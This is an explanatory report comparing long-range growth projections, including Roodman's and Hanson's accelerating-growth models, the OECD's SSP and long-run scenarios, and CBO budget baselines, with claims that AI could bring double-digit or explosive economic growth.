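# Long-range economic projections and the possibility of explosive growth from AI

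## What long-range growth projections are, and what explosive growth would mean

A long-range growth projection is an estimate of how large an economy will be several decades from now, often in 2050 or 2100. Governments need these projections to judge whether they can keep paying pensions and servicing debt, and climate researchers need them to estimate how much energy a richer world will use. Official projections generally show the richest economies growing at roughly one to two percent a year throughout the period. Some economists and AI researchers instead describe a century in which machines take over most work and research, and output grows by 10 percent, 30 percent or more a year.

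As yearly rates, these look like a disagreement about degree. Compounded from 2026 to 2100, they have almost nothing in common:

| Growth per year | Years to double | Output in 2100 as a multiple of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 percent | 54 | 2.6 |
| 2 percent | 35 | 4.3 |
| 10 percent | 7.3 | 1,150 |
| 30 percent | 2.6 | 270 million |

The multiple is (1 + g)^74, where g is the yearly growth rate and 74 is the number of years. Because growth compounds, small differences in the rate produce large differences in the size of the economy over a long horizon. A projection of 1.6 percent growth gives an economy 44 percent larger in 2100 than a projection of 1.1 percent, though a half-point gap is barely visible in one year's statistics.

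In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. Twice as rich sounds like a lot, but it takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make people ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. Moll and Imas suspect that most people would name much lower growth rates if they started with how much richer people will be.

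### The vocabulary

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything an economy produces for final use in a year. Gross world product is the sum of every country's GDP. Growth figures normally refer to real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation. Total output can grow because there are more people or because each person produces more. This distinction matters because the best-known evidence for steady growth concerns output per person in one country, while the best-known evidence for acceleration concerns the total output of the world.

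Growth accounting splits economic growth among its sources. In the textbook version, output is Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is labor, α is a number around 0.3, and A is total factor productivity (TFP), or output per combined unit of labor and capital. Output growth therefore equals TFP growth, plus α times capital growth, plus (1−α) times labor growth. If α is 0.3, capital growth of 3 percent contributes 0.9 points to output growth, and labor growth of 0.5 percent contributes 0.35 points. If output grows by 2.5 percent, the remaining 1.25 points are TFP growth. Economists can't observe TFP directly, so they calculate it as a residual. Its growth is their usual measure of technical progress, for want of a better one.

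The frontier is the productivity level of the most advanced economies. Poorer countries can grow quickly for a while by copying what already works in those economies, but the frontier advances only when someone discovers something new. Long-range projections therefore depend heavily on how fast the frontier is assumed to advance.

A projection is a path computed from stated assumptions, and the people who publish it need not think it the most likely future. A forecast is a prediction of what is most likely to happen. A scenario is one of several contrasting projections, usually published without a probability, and a baseline is the reference projection against which analysts measure policies or alternative scenarios. These terms are easily confused. After a few citations, a baseline that assumes productivity will keep growing as before can be mistaken for what economists expect.

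Double-digit growth means 10 percent a year or more. In this report, explosive growth means output growing by about 30 percent a year or more, roughly ten times the recent world rate. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) applied the same threshold to gross world product. People in the AI industry cite growth rates above and below that threshold. In examples collected by Moll and Imas, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner of 30 percent and beyond. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has spoken of economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year.

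Growth is superexponential when the growth rate itself keeps rising, however high or low it is. An economy growing at a constant 30 percent a year is explosive but only exponential. One whose growth rate starts at 2 percent and rises by a tenth of itself every year is superexponential from the beginning, though the rate takes 17 years to pass 10 percent and 29 to pass 30 percent. Some papers call any superexponential growth "explosive", which can cause confusion. In certain models the growth rate rises so quickly that output reaches infinity at a finite date, called a singularity, which means the model must break down before then.

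### A century and a half at 2 percent

Since 1870, US output per person has stayed remarkably close to a path of 2 percent growth a year. It fell far below that path in the Great Depression but later returned to it. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, bases an argument about AI on this pattern. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his list of innovations from the period: electrification, the internal combustion engine, airplanes, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers, and the internet. Many of these also automated parts of research through better instruments, but none visibly changed the long-run growth rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

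*The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) attributes the chart's 2 percent growth since the 1950s to specific sources rather than to a law of nature. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) contributed 1.3 percentage points, a better-educated workforce 0.5, and a larger share of the population in work 0.2. Of the 1.3 points from TFP, 0.7 came from a rising share of effort going into research, 0.3 from a better match between people and jobs, and 0.3 from population growth. In 1960, before much of the improvement in matching, white men made up 94 percent of American doctors, lawyers and managers.

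Most of these sources of growth have to run out. Schooling rose by almost a year per decade in the twentieth century and has since nearly stalled. Investment in research, software and similar products rose from around 1 percent of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6 percent, and that share cannot rise forever. Jones estimates that the part of growth that could last is about 0.3 percent a year, and even that requires a growing population.

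This view rests on the theory of semi-endogenous growth, in which ideas get harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more research effort. The standard example is computer chips, whose density doubled every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If the theory is right, the great inventions may have kept growth from slowing, and AI could be the next such invention, sustaining 2 percent growth for a few more decades. There are already signs of a slowdown, as TFP growth in US private business fell from 1.1 percent a year in 1990–2003 to 0.6 percent in the two decades after.

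*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that TFP rises by roughly equal amounts each year, rather than by the equal percentages that steady exponential growth implies. An index that gains one point a year grows by 1 percent when it stands at 100 and by half a percent when it stands at 200. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that professional forecasts also fit this pattern better. If these papers are right, projections that hold TFP growth at a constant percentage are too high. But Philippon also finds that the yearly increment jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930, so his account allows for sudden improvement.

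The steady record is strong evidence against inferring very fast growth from an impressive technology alone, since that inference would have been wrong several times since 1870. It is much weaker evidence about what happens if machines can do everything that workers and researchers do, because no invention on the list could. Charles Jones himself calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though he expects the tasks that still need people to slow the acceleration.

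### Twelve thousand years of acceleration

World economic growth has sped up since people began farming. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while early doublings probably took millennia. Two attempts to project future growth from this acceleration have shaped much of the later discussion.

The first came from the economist Robin Hanson, whose paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until late 2000) describes history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each with its own constant rate. In the version he preferred, the world economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and was moving towards doubling every 6.3 years under industry. Each new mode was about 140 to 250 times faster than the one before. If the next mode sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every one to two and a half weeks.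 To estimate when that mode might begin, Hanson assumed that the industrial era would last for about as many doublings as earlier eras had. Different ways of counting doublings gave dates of 1976 and 1996, which had already passed when he wrote, and 2067, 2075 and 2120.

This is a very small sample. Recorded economic history contains only two such transitions, and Hanson got a third ratio by treating the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as a separate growth mode. He also tested the method using only data up to 1900. His preferred model predicted a 22-fold rise in world output by 2000, but the actual rise was 37-fold, and he concluded that the model's timing was less reliable than its growth rates. Growth since he wrote has been slower than projected. Output was then doubling about every 15 years, and the doubling time should have been shrinking towards six years, but the doubling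 that ended in 2019 took 19.

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replaced the separate modes with a single curve. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assembled estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE, when four million people produced some $1.6 billion a year in 1990 dollars, to 2019, when the figure was $73.6 trillion. That is a factor of 46,000 in twelve millennia (growth of 30 percent a year would do it in 41 years). At the core of his model is the equation

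growth rate = s × y^B,

where y is world output, s a constant, and B the strength of the feedback from size to growth. With B at zero, growth is exponential. With any B above zero it is superexponential, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman added random shocks at every instant, so that plagues and lucky inventions could shift the path, and estimated B at 0.55.

With feedback of that size, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent, so the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the following ones take 13.7, then 9.3, then 6.4, and the whole infinite series takes 63 years. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make the infinity avoidable, but it didn't. Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model puts the median date of the explosion at 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that none ever comes at about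 1 in 10^69. The model reaches explosive growth in the ordinary sense a little earlier. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a post by one of his colleagues, derives a 50 percent chance of growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2043.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), his account for general readers, Roodman treats the infinity as a sign that the equation is being applied outside the range where it holds. Real innovations take time to spread, production uses up natural resources, and people change course when circumstances change. When he added resources that a growing economy depletes, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than the past two calm centuries suggest, and that AI is the most plausible route to another acceleration.

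### Where the curve fails

Roodman tested the model against the history it describes. If the model were right, actual output would fall randomly above and below its median prediction. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions from earlier data, and from 1960 onward output falls further and further below the prediction. Without the shocks, the fitted curve implies growth of 1 / (0.55 × years left until 2047), or about 6.5 percent in 2019, whereas actual world growth had averaged 3.7 percent since 2000.

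The projected date of the explosion also moves later as more data are added. When Roodman ended his preferred data series in 2000, the median date was 2031. Extending the series to 2019 moved the median to 2047. With an alternative set of historical estimates, also ending in 2000, the projected date was 2022.

An older prediction of this kind no longer holds either. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of population figures and announced, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and had halved by the time Roodman wrote.

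The model does worst on output per person, the quantity in Jones's chart. When it is fitted to that series, the typical simulated history explodes by 6600 BCE. Roodman had warned that a one-variable model suits total output better. The reason is that until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so growth in world output was mostly growth in population. Over those millennia it was mainly population growth that accelerated, and living standards took off only at the end.

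Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, looked into the sources of the early data and called most premodern growth figures "extremely unreliable". For example, a 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer, the first to test the accelerating curve with proper statistics, used population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE that seem to come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up around the industrial revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an ancient trend, and thinks a one-off transition explains the data at least as well.

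Roodman's series has the same weakness. He assumes an income of $400 a head in 10,000 BCE, and between the few later dates with independent estimates he lets income rise and fall with population. As a result, income drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans grew richer after the Black Death. He tested for errors by scaling the whole series down and then up, with larger corrections for older dates, and the projected explosion moved only to 2050 or 2043. But each test moves every early figure in the same direction. Garfinkel worries that independent errors at different dates could create or hide an acceleration between them, and the tests don't check for that.

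Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who replied to Garfinkel at length, accepted that the population figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. He still preferred continuous acceleration to a series of separate modes, because it needs fewer adjustable numbers and because growth kept accelerating after 1500, where the data are decent. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals one, as in Kremer's results, even though any B above zero leads to a singularity. But he was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all over.

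Garfinkel has the stronger argument about the data, but even if the industrial revolution was a one-off, another such change could happen, and one or two cases are too few to estimate its probability. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* (2021) argues that Hanson's separate modes have much the same implications as Roodman's curve, but admits that there is no strong reason for the modes to follow any pattern. The long record shows that growth rates can change substantially, but we can't use it to predict when explosive growth would occur. The 1 in 10^69 figure is a probability calculated within a model that the last sixty years of growth already contradict.

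### How both records can be true

The acceleration of growth over the past 10,000 years is compatible with steady growth over the last 150 if ideas come from people. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop produces superexponential growth even when ideas get harder to find. During the demographic transition, families had fewer children as countries grew richer, so extra output stopped increasing the population. Davidson explains both trends this way, and the post on Roodman's model also concludes that idea-based theories are consistent with growth not having accelerated since 1880.

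Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while growth per person hardly changed. If population growth determined growth per person, one would expect a fourfold decline to have some visible effect. Jones can answer that more schooling and more research made up for the decline. This works arithmetically, but it makes it something of a coincidence that growth per person stayed so steady.

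Still, this account shifts the debate from which curve best fits the data to what mechanism drives growth. On this view, growth stopped accelerating because greater wealth no longer led to more people who could produce ideas. If AI systems can do research, each increase in output could again add researchers by paying for more of these systems.

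## Climate scenarios to 2100: the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways and the OECD's projections

A projection can show growth accelerating on its own only if it includes a link from higher output back to more ideas. The best-known projections for the rest of this century, the GDP figures attached to the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), have no such link. The SSPs are five stories about how society might develop to 2100. Thousands of climate studies use them, as does the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. In *The IPCC Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs)*, Welch (2024), one of their harshest critics, calls them "perhaps the most influential economic policy analyses today".

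### What the pathways are for

Climate models need estimates of future carbon emissions, which depend on how many people there are, how rich they are and what fuels they burn. Researchers designed the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) to differ in how hard it is to cut emissions (the challenge to mitigation) and to live with a warmer climate (the challenge to adaptation). They wrote one story for each of the four combinations of easy and hard, and a fifth in which both challenges are moderate.

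| Pathway | The story in brief | Cutting emissions | Adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, Sustainability | Countries cooperate, technology advances quickly, and better education keeps families small | Easy | Easy |
| SSP2, Middle of the Road | Current trends more or less continue | Moderate | Moderate |
| SSP3, Regional Rivalry | Little cooperation, slow technical progress, poor schooling, a fast-growing population | Hard | Hard |
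| SSP4, Inequality | Rich countries develop new technology while poor ones lack schools and access to trade | Easy | Hard |
| SSP5, Fossil-fueled Development | Rapid growth run on coal, oil and gas, with good education | Hard | Easy |

The pathways were designed to differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and adapt to climate change, and the range of growth rates is a by-product. SSP5 grows fastest because its storyline requires high emissions and people rich enough to protect themselves. The designers did not choose it as an upper limit on economic growth. Dellink says in *Long-term economic growth and environmental pressure*, an early account of the OECD's figures, that the SSPs do not cover the full range of plausible economic projections.

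None of the five pathways includes new climate policies or economic damage from warming, so researchers add those themselves. They typically take one pathway, choose a limit on warming, and use an integrated assessment model (one that joins the economy, emissions and the climate) to work out what it would take to stay within the limit. They usually take GDP as given. According to JGCRI's *GCAM Shared-Socioeconomic Pathways*, the team behind one such model, GCAM, takes population and GDP from the SSP teams and adds its own assumptions about such things as the cost of power plants and the productivity of farms. Anything the GDP teams leave out is therefore also missing from the climate studies unless researchers add it.

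Teams at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research each produced GDP figures for the original SSPs. IIASA, which hosts the SSP database, recommends trying all three sets, but selected the OECD's as the "illustrative" one for users who need a single version. It warns them not to treat that set as central or representative.

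The first full release of the SSP projections came out in 2013. Riahi and van Vuuren announced a replacement in *New release of the socioeconomic projections of the SSPs (version 3.0)*, with GDP figures from two teams, the OECD's and one that IIASA runs with the Vienna University of Economics and Business. The current release is version 3.2, from May 2025. IIASA asks users to cite the OECD team for its GDP figures (*Basic Drivers*, 2025).

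### How the OECD team gets from people to GDP

The OECD team's model, ENV-Growth, extends the growth accounting in the previous section and runs it forward for each country separately. For the first few years, the modelers copy short-term forecasts from the OECD and the International Monetary Fund. After that, they build up GDP from its components.

The projections start with each pathway's population by age, sex and education, supplied by demographers at IIASA. To get total employment, the modelers multiply each group by the share that works or looks for work and assume that unemployment gradually approaches 2 percent everywhere. They then convert average years of schooling into an index of worker productivity, so more schooling raises the effective size of the workforce.

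In the model, 5 percent of the capital stock wears out each year and new investment adds to it. The share of GDP that a country invests moves slowly towards the "golden rule", the level that gives the highest consumption in the long run. The model treats energy separately because it is an input for every country and a source of income for oil and gas producers. Countries that use energy more efficiently can produce more with the same fuel, and producers lose income as their reserves run down.

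The last component is TFP, and over a century it matters most for rich countries. Each country has a long-term frontier of its own, which depends on its regulations, on fixed national characteristics and on a worldwide rate of frontier growth. Its productivity rises because the frontier moves and because the country catches up with it. Leaving out the details, the rule is

productivity growth = g + v × ln(F / P),

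where g is the growth rate of the frontier, F the frontier level of productivity, P the country's own level, and v the share of the logarithmic gap that it closes each year. In ENV-Growth, v is higher for countries that are more open to trade. Across all the drivers, the speeds of convergence lie between 1 and 5 percent a year.

Suppose a hypothetical country has a quarter of frontier productivity and closes 2 percent of the gap, measured in logarithms, each year. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so catching up initially adds about 2.8 percentage points to its annual growth. If the frontier advances by 1 percent a year, the country starts out growing at 3.8 percent. After 35 years it has reached half the frontier level, and catching up adds only 1.4 points. After 74 years it has reached 73 percent, and catching up adds 0.6 points. This is why poor countries in the SSPs can grow quickly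 for decades and then slow down. Catching up can at most quadruple the productivity of a country that starts at a quarter of the frontier.

### Where an explosion would have to come from

Everything else depends on g, the rate of frontier growth, which the modelers chose to suit each story: high for SSP5, medium high for SSP1, medium for SSP2 and SSP4, and low for SSP3. Dellink calls TFP an indicator of "exogenous technical progress", meaning progress that the model takes as given. A world that becomes ten times richer in SSP5 therefore can't use the money to employ more researchers, human or artificial, and speed up frontier growth. In the terms of Roodman's equation, the feedback from the economy's size to its growth is zero.

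The other drivers can't produce explosive growth either. Population and schooling are taken from demographers' projections, and people can only spend so many years at school. Capital responds to output, but with diminishing returns. If capital earns a third of income, doubling the ratio of capital to output gives a one-time increase in output per worker of about 40 percent. To sustain growth this way, the ratio would have to keep doubling, but in ENV-Growth investment moves towards a stable share of GDP. The model could show output growing by 30 percent a year only if someone entered a very high rate of frontier growth.

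The second team's model, described in *GDP Projections under the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways* (Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann, 2024), has a little more feedback. Productivity depends on distance from the frontier and on the population's age and education, so educated people can innovate as well as copy. But the number of educated people comes from the same fixed demographic projections, so higher output doesn't increase the number of educated people who can develop new ideas.

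Both teams' approach is common. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, surveyed the field and found broad agreement on method. Most studies use a growth model that takes labor and technology as given, and assume that countries' technology converges. Their results differ widely for developing regions but tend to agree for advanced economies. That agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because rich countries have little catching up to do. Their projected growth mostly reproduces the rate modelers assumed for the technological frontier, and modelers who look at the same recent decades will assume similar rates.

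### How rich the pathways make the world

Welch lists the original OECD figures for income per person in 2100. World income per person in 2010 was a little under $10,000 in the same units (2005 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries). Comparing the two gives rough multiples and growth rates.

| Pathway | Assumed frontier growth | World income per person in 2100 | Multiple of 2010 | Average growth per year |
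|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Medium high | Between SSP2 and SSP5 | More than 6 | More than 2 percent |
| SSP2 | Medium | $60,000 | 6 | 2.0 percent |
| SSP3 | Low | $21,000 | 2 | 0.9 percent |
| SSP4 | Medium | $38,000 | 4 | 1.5 percent |
| SSP5 | High | $139,000 | 14 | 3.0 percent |

(Welch gives $13,000 for SSP1. This must be a misprint, because Dellink places SSP1 somewhat above SSP2.)

The early version that Dellink describes has slightly higher growth in SSP5, with income per person rising 16-fold and total output more than 18-fold. World income per person grows by well over 2 percent a year throughout the century. Much of this growth comes from poorer countries catching up with richer ones, and by 2100 differences in income between countries have almost disappeared. Growth in rich countries is steadier and slows over the coming decades as their populations age.

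These numbers are large by the standards of ordinary economic debate. In SSP5, the average person in 2100 is more than twice as rich as the average American today. But the growth rates are low compared with those in the AI debate. Output in SSP5 grows 18-fold in ninety years, which would take about thirty years at 10 percent annual growth and eleven at 30 percent. Even the most optimistic of the five scenarios therefore includes neither double-digit nor explosive growth.

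In *Updating the economic projections of the SSPs* (Dellink, Chateau and colleagues, 2024), the OECD team says it kept the storylines and made no major change to the method. It added new population and education figures, extended the short-term forecasts to 2028, improved the rule for investment, and accounted for the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and swings in commodity prices. The paper's charts show growth for rich, middle-income and poor countries in all five pathways on an axis that ends at 8 percent a year, so no group reaches double digits.

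Crespo Cuaresma and Zellmann lowered their projections of income per person, on average, in every pathway. They cite weaker progress in education, smaller productivity gains and slower catching up. In their new version of SSP5, most countries average between 1 and 3 percent growth a year from 2025 to 2100, while in the 2013 version some reached about 4 percent. Their projections are also lower on average than the OECD team's.

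Comparing dollar amounts between the old and new releases is misleading, because the teams switched from 2005 to 2017 prices and updated their estimates of each country's purchasing power. That change alone multiplied Ghana's income by 2.5 and that of the United States by 1.3, so Ghana's income relative to the American level nearly doubled without anyone there becoming richer. In a convergence model, such a revision also lowers projected growth, because a country closer to the leader has less catching up to do. At the 2 percent convergence speed of the invented example, and using relative income as a proxy for relative productivity, a revision of this size lowers a country's initial growth by about 1.3 percentage points. The OECD team cites such effects as a reason for rerunning the whole model instead of inserting new data into the old projections.

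### The OECD's official scenarios

OECD staff produce the SSP numbers, but these come with a disclaimer that they "are not official OECD projections" and that member governments weren't consulted. The OECD's official long-run scenarios come from its economists' Long-Term Model. *OECD global long-run economic scenarios* (Guillemette, 2025) presents the latest edition, which models 139 countries individually and is the first to extend to 2100, where earlier editions stopped at 2060.

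World output growth falls from around 2.9 percent a year now to 2.7 percent in the early 2030s, 2.1 percent in the early 2040s and about 1.3 percent later in the century. Most of the slowdown comes from demography. Growth in the working-age population contributes 1.2 percentage points today and turns negative in the early 2080s. China's share of world growth falls from almost a third now to zero by the late 2050s. Growth in output per person declines less, from about 2 percent to 1.25 percent by 2050, and then stays roughly level. It averages 1.5 percent a year to 2050 in the OECD countries and 2.6 percent in the large emerging economies.

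The method resembles that of ENV-Growth, with the United States as the common frontier. In place of TFP the model uses labor efficiency, which multiplies the number of workers. A country with average institutions closes about 1.3 percent of its remaining gap each year. The speed rises with the rule of law, economic openness and stable prices, all of which the scenarios freeze at today's values. Frontier growth is again a number from outside. Guillemette sets it at 1 percent a year, roughly the average for the advanced members of the G20 over the past three decades. For the world as a whole to 2050, labor efficiency grows by 1.3 percent a year, made up of

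- 1.0 points from technical progress at the frontier,
- 0.6 points from catching up,
- minus 0.1 points from climate damage, and
- minus 0.2 points from "momentum", the part of a country's recent performance that the other terms don't explain, which fades with a half-life of about six years.

Since labor earns two-thirds of income in this model, the 1 percent growth rate corresponds to TFP growth of about 0.67 percent a year, close to what US private business has managed since 2003. That makes it a reasonable reading of the last twenty years. But it means that in the long run American output per worker grows at only half the 2 percent a year that output per person has averaged since 1870. Someone who expects AI only to sustain that older trend, as electricity and computers did, is therefore predicting growth well above the OECD's baseline.

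Until 2019 the OECD assumed 1.5 percent. It cut the figure because productivity growth had slowed across advanced economies, and over 75 years the cut lowers projected output by about 31 percent. That effect is a useful comparison for the six scenarios Guillemette presents, which instead concern how much damage warming does, whether countries switch to clean energy by 2050, and how fast the cost of cutting emissions declines.

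Two of the six scenarios continue recent trends. With a middling estimate of climate damage, warming of 2.5°C reduces world output in 2100 by nearly 9 percent. With a high estimate, the loss is 36 percent. The other four assume a successful energy transition. Guillemette's summary for general readers, *New OECD long-run scenarios focus on the trade-off between carbon mitigation*, compares when the transition raises output above the trend scenario. If damage is high and costs fall quickly, this happens in the mid-2040s. With middling damage, it happens in about 2085 if costs fall quickly, and not by 2100 if they fall slowly.

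Moving from the middle to the high damage curve lowers output in 2100 by about 25 to 30 percent, depending on how one counts the damage already done. The OECD therefore devotes its scenarios to an uncertainty that affects output in 2100 about as much as the half-point cut it made to its assumed rate of technical progress between editions. Guillemette lists that rate among the uncertainties, but all six scenarios keep it at 1 percent.

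AI appears neither in his description of the baseline nor among the caveats in the OECD's *Annex A. Additional methodological information*. The annex's general rule is that readers should take the projections to assume that missing factors stay as they are. For AI, that assumption was out of date before the paper appeared. OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann seems to expect more from AI than the projections assume. China Daily (2025) reports him as saying that the spread of AI should have "a significant beneficial impact" on productivity growth over the medium to long term.

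Cormann gave no figure in that remark, and the two positions may be closer than they sound. A lasting gain of half a percentage point a year would be significant by normal standards and would return the OECD to the rate it used before 2019. Liu and McKibbin give AI a similar role in their own projections to 2050, where it might offset the expected slowdown in rich countries. They write that some major breakthroughs will probably occur, but that their nature is too uncertain to justify including them in baselines. That is a fair reason to keep breakthroughs out of the central path, but a less convincing one for leaving them out of alternative scenarios, which exist to explore what modelers can't predict. The OECD already uses alternative scenarios this way for climate damage, where published estimates differ by a factor of ten.

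### Critics who want lower growth, and some who want AI

The SSPs' growth projections have drawn plenty of criticism, mostly for being too high or too smooth. Buhaug and Vestby (2019), in *On Growth Projections in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, object that the projections show poor countries catching up steadily, when in reality their growth has suffered long interruptions. They note that all three original teams used the same basic growth model, and that the quantitative scenarios leave out the politics and security described in the narratives. As a result, they argue, even the gloomiest pathway is too optimistic for the poorest countries, and studies based on it probably understate what climate change will cost them. They want future versions to include the chance of growth disruptions, estimated from political conditions.

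Their evidence concerns the bottom of the range, but their criticism applies more widely. A model in which every country converges smoothly towards a frontier cannot produce abrupt change in either direction, so it leaves out sudden accelerations as well as civil wars and debt crises.

Welch objects that the IPCC attaches no probabilities to the SSPs, so in principle an outcome with one chance in a billion could get as much attention as the most likely one. He splits emissions into population, income per person and emissions per unit of GDP, looks at how each has changed in the past, and concludes that none of the five pathways combines plausible values of all three. In his central alternative, income keeps growing roughly as it has over the last one or two centuries. He also doubts that the pathways' stories fit their numbers. For example, it isn't obvious why an unequal world should find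 it easy to cut emissions.

The SSPs' growth projections look less unusual on their own than this suggests, at least for the United States. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) compares the original pathways with probabilistic projections from the research institute Resources for the Future, and the SSPs' US growth figures all fall within the long-run range of those projections. The two findings are compatible because a scenario can combine individually plausible elements in an implausible way.

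Welch's approach would make matters worse for anyone interested in AI. If the range of admissible growth rates comes from the past two centuries, a scenario with 10 percent growth is excluded whatever its merits. Excluding it would be right if the future resembles that period, but the test can't establish whether it will, and Roodman's much longer series shows how strongly the answer depends on where the data begin. Assigning probabilities is a good idea, but taking them entirely from a period of steady growth rules out explosive growth in advance.

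In *Take the Under*, the policy writer Roger Pielke Jr. also argues for a narrower range. He says that forecasters keep revising population and GDP downward, and that climate research should move away from extreme assumptions such as the almost 13 billion people of SSP3. From the opposite political direction, El Skaf (2025), in *Post-Growth and the Lack of Diversity in the Scenario Framework*, objects that all five pathways assume the world economy will grow until 2100. He regards this as a value judgment that the IPCC, which is supposed to be neutral about policy, passes on to governments as if it were settled. If growth is assumed, scenarios that meet the climate targets have to rely on removing carbon from the air or on growing without emitting. He wants the framework to include pathways in which rich countries stop pursuing growth.

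El Skaf would include such pathways for the sake of diversity and judge their feasibility afterwards. Whether or not one shares his view of growth, the same rule would also include scenarios of very fast growth. These too would change the range of climate policies available, since a much richer world could afford more protection and more carbon removal, but might also use far more energy.

The only prominent request that clearly concerns new technology came in 2024, when Carlsen and colleagues asked for AI to be included in the SSPs. AI would be easy to add to the narratives but awkward to add to the GDP projections, because ENV-Growth doesn't represent machines that do research. The modelers could raise the rate of frontier growth in one pathway, but they would have to take the new rate from another source, such as a model of automation or a survey of experts.

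### The scenarios for the next IPCC report

Van Vuuren and colleagues (2026) set out the design of the next round of scenarios, which climate-modeling groups around the world will all run as part of a project called CMIP7. According to *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the consortium of integrated assessment modelers (IAMC), the highest emissions in the new set are lower than before, and the lowest scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C. Warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100. The two main changes narrow the range of emissions at both ends, and neither has to do with faster economic growth.

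For the report, the IPCC's authors also draw on a database to which any research team can submit scenarios. Scenario Compass' *Contribution to IPCC AR7* lists the subjects they particularly want: equity and justice, temporary overshoot of temperature targets, links between the report's different parts, and scenarios that depart from a middle-of-the-road extension of current trends. AI isn't on the list, though it would fit under the last item. The deadline for the first draft passed on 29 September 2026, but the authors will consider later submissions for the second draft, in 2027.

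## US budget projections: the official baseline and the AI scenarios tested against it

Unlike climate modelers, US budget analysts have already considered how AI could affect growth. AI accounts for a small part of the growth in the official US baseline, and in 2026 three groups of economists calculated what would happen to the federal debt if AI contributed more. Growth matters because they measure debt relative to GDP, so a given debt is less of a burden on a larger economy.

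### How the baseline works

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is the nonpartisan agency that gives Congress its budget estimates. Its ten-year baseline, published in February (CBO 2026), assumes that tax and spending laws generally stay as they are, so temporary tax cuts expire on schedule even if Congress is likely to extend them. CBO makes an exception for Social Security, the public pension program. It assumes that the program will keep paying full benefits after its retirement fund runs out of reserves, which happens in 2032 according to a summary by AEI, a think tank.

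CBO's growth rates come close to being a forecast, because the agency aims for "the middle of the range of likely outcomes" under current law, as it explained in a January update (CBO, 2026). But the debt figures also depend on Congress leaving current law unchanged for decades, which nobody expects. CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios* therefore calls the long-term projections a point of comparison for proposed laws, not predictions.

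CBO uses a model of the short-run economy for the first five years and relies on estimates of economic capacity for the next five, according to the *February 2026 CBO Baseline Webinar* (2026) from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits. Capacity is the number of available workers multiplied by what each can produce at a sustainable pace. In *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026), CBO projects that capacity will grow by 2.1 percent a year until 2030 and by 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036.

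CBO then extends the baseline by another twenty years, mostly with fixed rules. Discretionary spending, which Congress sets each year, including for defense, rises with inflation for ten years and then gradually shifts to growing with GDP. Health spending per patient grows faster than GDP per person by a specified amount. The workforce depends on demography, and CBO's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects that population growth will slow from 0.3 percent a year in the coming decade to 0.1 percent afterwards. GDP growth averages about 1.7 percent a year over the 30 years.

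CBO projects that total factor productivity in the nonfarm business sector, about three-quarters of the economy, will grow by 1.1 percent a year. AI accounts for 0.1 percentage points of that growth in the first decade, which makes the sector about 1 percent more productive by 2036 than it would be without AI. CBO has not published a figure for AI's contribution in later years.

CBO also estimates a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP, which includes inflation, will grow by an average of 2.7 to 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. With inflation at 2 percent, that is real growth of roughly 0.7 to 3.1 percent a year. Double-digit growth would be far above this range.

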